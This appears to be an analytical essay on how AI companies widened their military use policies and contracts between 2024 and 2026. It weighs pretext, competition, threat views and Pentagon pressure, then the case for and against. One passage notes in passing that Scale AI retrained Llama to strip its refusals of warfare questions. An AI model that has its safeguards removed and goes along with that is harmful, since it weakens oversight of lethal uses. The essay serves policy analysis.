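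Contractors and people who download a model can also use it for new tasks without any change in its maker's rules. The Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft during the ban. Croxton reported that Palantir's Maven has repeatedly replaced older systems, and each time the language model inside it may gain the old system's users and their work. Downloaders can take a model even further from its first purpose. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Scale AI's Defense Llama alongside China's ChatBIT.

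These patterns can combine. Anthropic's exceptions allowed Palantir to offer Claude on classified networks, and the military reportedly used Claude through Palantir's software in the Maduro raid. By then, the Pentagon was demanding a contract without limits. Some of these changes are easier to see than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a public policy, but much about the contracts became known only through leaks and a lawsuit, and a contractor's new use of a model may leave no public trace.

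### Was the first purpose a pretext?

If the modest purposes were a pretext, the companies would probably have had wider uses in mind from the start and put little effort into the advertised ones.

Some of OpenAI's record fits. Its talks about preventing suicide among veterans have no known result, and in 2025 it described a contract as a way to improve administration, though the contract covered warfighting. But the DARPA contest finished and produced working tools. According to NBC San Diego, OpenAI also told CNBC in January 2024 that it wanted to allow the military uses it agreed with, so it didn't present its two examples as a complete list.

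Anthropic's early record raises a similar suspicion. The D.C. Circuit wrote in its April 2026 order, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Anthropic announced the Palantir arrangement that November, so this use began either before the announcement or within eight weeks of it. The announcement had emphasised data analysis and document review. However, the order gives no details, and "in connection with" could mean only that Claude summarised an intelligence report.

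The theory fails for Meta, which named operational planning from the start, and for xAI, which had no modest initial purpose. No public document shows a company planning the later uses while it advertised the earlier ones.

Sarah Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* offers a more plausible account. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules. She thinks frontier companies keep their policies vague and change them often to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. On this view, a company in 2024 could avoid writing a rule that would stop it from helping with targeting in 2026, without knowing that it would want to do so. Shoker relies on public reporting rather than inside documents, but OpenAI's history fits her description well, especially its decision to remove a plain ban when a narrow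 exception would have covered the DARPA work.

### Did the companies change their view of the threat?

AI executives often say that democracies must have better AI than their adversaries. If a new view of the threat led the companies to widen their stated uses, we would expect them to have given this reason when they changed their rules, and to have tried to keep their technology away from those adversaries.

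Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that gave a geopolitical reason for military work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the work as a way to defend democracies, and the company sought it out. Google also cited international competition when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

OpenAI doesn't fit the pattern well. In January 2024 it talked about clarity, cybersecurity and veterans, and it made its argument about democracies and adversaries nine months later. Meta warned about China while publishing models that the Chinese military could download. Elon Musk warned about autonomous weapons and later bid to build drone-swarm software, but the bid alone doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about the danger.

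Srnicek's book puts less weight on sincere fear. Public Seminar's (2026) discussion of the book describes a fusion of technology companies with state interests that departs from Silicon Valley's earlier free-market ideals. A company that expects to profit from rivalry with China has a reason to stress that rivalry, whether or not its executives believe in it. The public record isn't enough to separate the two motives, except perhaps where a company's view harms its own interests.

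### Did competition make refusal costly?

The events of early 2026 fit this explanation closely. xAI accepted the clause, then OpenAI, then Google. Google had asked for tighter limits and apparently got only weak ones, but it could point out that its competitors had similar terms. Each acceptance made the next company's refusal less useful, because the Pentagon could buy the same service elsewhere.

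Competition explains the start of the process less well. OpenAI moved first among the five in 2024, when no frontier rival had a Pentagon deal for it to match. The immediate money was also small, with the Pentagon at first committing only about $2 million to each of its four contractors in 2025, although Jacobin calls the prospect of Pentagon funding "too tempting to refuse".

*How AI Companies Got Caught Up in US Military Efforts*, an extract from Srnicek's book, makes a subtler economic argument. It points to the immense cost of building AI models and to research showing that the defence sector often helped earlier general-purpose technologies overcome slow adoption. This helps explain why a company would accept a small contract in the hope of becoming a standard supplier, and why several companies, all facing similar costs, entered the market at about the same time.

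Anthropic lost business by refusing, and it says the Pentagon's designation also damaged its reputation before a planned share sale, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Because the designation was a government penalty, these losses are poor evidence of how ordinary competition would have affected a company that refused.

Anthropic's refusal also helped it commercially. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Claude topped the App Store as OpenAI accepted its deal, and suggests that Anthropic's stated mission may suit its market better than critics assumed. A surge in downloads is weak evidence of lasting revenue, but it shows that a company with many ordinary customers can gain from turning the military down.

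### Were narrow purposes unstable from the start?

The same language model can work on a list of spare parts or a list of targets without being rebuilt. If this generality made it hard to keep purposes narrow, uses should have spread wherever people had open access to a model and stayed narrow where someone else set the task.

Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up in 2023, identified more than 180 possible uses of generative AI in defence, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models*. Few officials with such a list would buy a general model for only one use. In DARPA's contest, by contrast, the organisers set the problem and scored the answers, and the work remained defensive bug-fixing.

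The models' generality can't explain when their uses widened, because they were just as general before the companies changed their rules. They also needed more work to be useful to soldiers. Ordinary versions refused many questions about warfare, so Anthropic built Claude Gov and Scale AI retrained Llama to remove those refusals. Generality made the wider uses easier to try, but the companies and their customers still had to choose them.

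### Did the government change its terms?

The Pentagon's demands explain the changes in stated uses after autumn 2025, when it began insisting on "all lawful uses", much better than they explain earlier changes. If the demands caused the later widening, companies with different rules should have converged, and OpenAI, Google and xAI did. Anthropic offered to give up most of its restrictions. Axios also reported that someone, apparently an official, acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with its three rivals.

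None of this can explain what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google did in 2024 and early 2025. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), drawing on earlier research and on surveys and interviews with business leaders, finds that the way the Pentagon buys AI is a significant reason why companies avoid working with it. The prototype agreements of 2025 removed some of the bureaucracy, but they came after the companies had changed their policies, so they could have encouraged those changes only if the companies anticipated the agreements.

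The companies may also have influenced the Pentagon. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley firms themselves remade defence contracting. The four 2025 contracts give this some support, since the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. But not all the companies wanted the clause they ended up with.

The change therefore most likely happened in two stages. In 2024 and early 2025, the companies chose to start working with the military, probably out of both commercial ambition and concern about rival states. From late 2025, the Pentagon used competition between the companies to get broader terms.

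### Two hard cases

Anthropic kept two fixed limits even though it faced the same competitors and the same clause as OpenAI, had more to lose on classified networks, and had already abandoned many restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which companies always give way. Competition and government pressure explain why Anthropic gave up so much, but not why it kept those two limits.

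Anthropic's beliefs are the obvious explanation for its two limits, since it suffered heavily for keeping them. But the limits rest on different beliefs, and the one on autonomous weapons depends mainly on Claude's unreliability, so better models could make it unnecessary. Shoker overstates the case in arguing that Anthropic's position would then be less restrictive than existing US policy, because the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The limit on mass surveillance also has a political basis, so better models would not make it unnecessary so easily.

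xAI is hard for the opposite reason. It offered the military almost everything at once, so there was no narrow purpose to become unstable and no pretext to drop. Why did it not begin modestly, as OpenAI had?

Companies may state a modest purpose mainly to reassure people who might object. By July 2025, xAI's four rivals had already made military work normal, and xAI had no pledge to explain away. OpenAI was still leading with health care and paperwork that summer, and Semafor's report suggests that its executives still worried about their staff. If this is right, a company's first stated purpose reflects its audience more than its plans. This is only an inference from a few cases, and Musk's politics may explain xAI's choice just as well.

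### The case for the widening

The strongest defence of the wider uses is that elected governments should decide how a country fights, an argument the Pentagon used against Anthropic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments and democracies, rather than vendors, should set policy on autonomous weapons. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

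Even some critics accept part of this. Shoker writes that democracy cannot survive on the goodwill of rich chief executives. If a company could forbid a lawful operation, voters could not remove the people who made that decision, though they can vote out a president.

Defenders can add that the companies did much of this openly. OpenAI announced its work with Anduril, Anthropic published its exceptions and Meta named its partners. These disclosures gave employees, customers and legislators a chance to object, and many did.

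A company that considers only the harm its model might do will undercount the harm to soldiers that the model could prevent. If a model can help an operator recognise a drone in time to save a barracks, refusing to supply it also harms the soldiers inside. The same may be true of a model that finds a fault in an aircraft before takeoff.

### The case against it

Critics can agree that elected governments should decide how the military uses AI and still ask which elected officials have decided anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Congress has not passed laws on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and must report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.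 A language model that drafts a list of targets for a human planner would probably fall outside both requirements.

The United States governs military AI through contracts instead of legislation. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but "profoundly inadequate". The public has no part in negotiating the contracts and usually can't read them, and the terms may differ between suppliers.

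Company rules do not fill the gap. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave, but has said that some specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution". *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls this an extraordinary admission, suggests that the military models may have no published rules, and concludes that such documents cannot replace democratic governance. Tech Policy Press would leave final authority over lawful use with the Pentagon, but thinks safeguards built into a model could back up the military's own oversight.

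Secrecy weakens the defence based on openness. The companies announced that they were working with the military, but the public learned about the Maduro raid from anonymous sources and about the contract terms mostly from a lawsuit. Warren wrote to Hegseth in March and again in July, when she said Congress still had almost no details of the contracts. If a senator who isn't in on the secret can't find out what the contracts allow, voters have little chance of judging them.

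Enforcement inside the Pentagon has weakened as its use of AI has grown. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, reports that the department has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, adds that the department is losing experienced purchasing staff just as it gives officials more power to waive rules. This is a serious problem for the democratic argument because a government that takes over responsibility from its suppliers needs enough people to carry it out.

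The claim about protecting soldiers also needs evidence that the systems work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models (large models like Claude and ChatGPT that people adapt to many tasks) give enemies new ways to attack military systems and could endanger the personnel who rely on them. The risk is greatest where a model is connected to many other systems, as in Maven. A well-tested drone defence is still useful, but adding a model may make a base less safe.

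No one has shown that AI made early American targeting safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it. Other changes in the campaign could have caused the rise, and the technology was older than today's language models. But anyone who defends the new models by saying they make strikes more precise should be able to point to better results.
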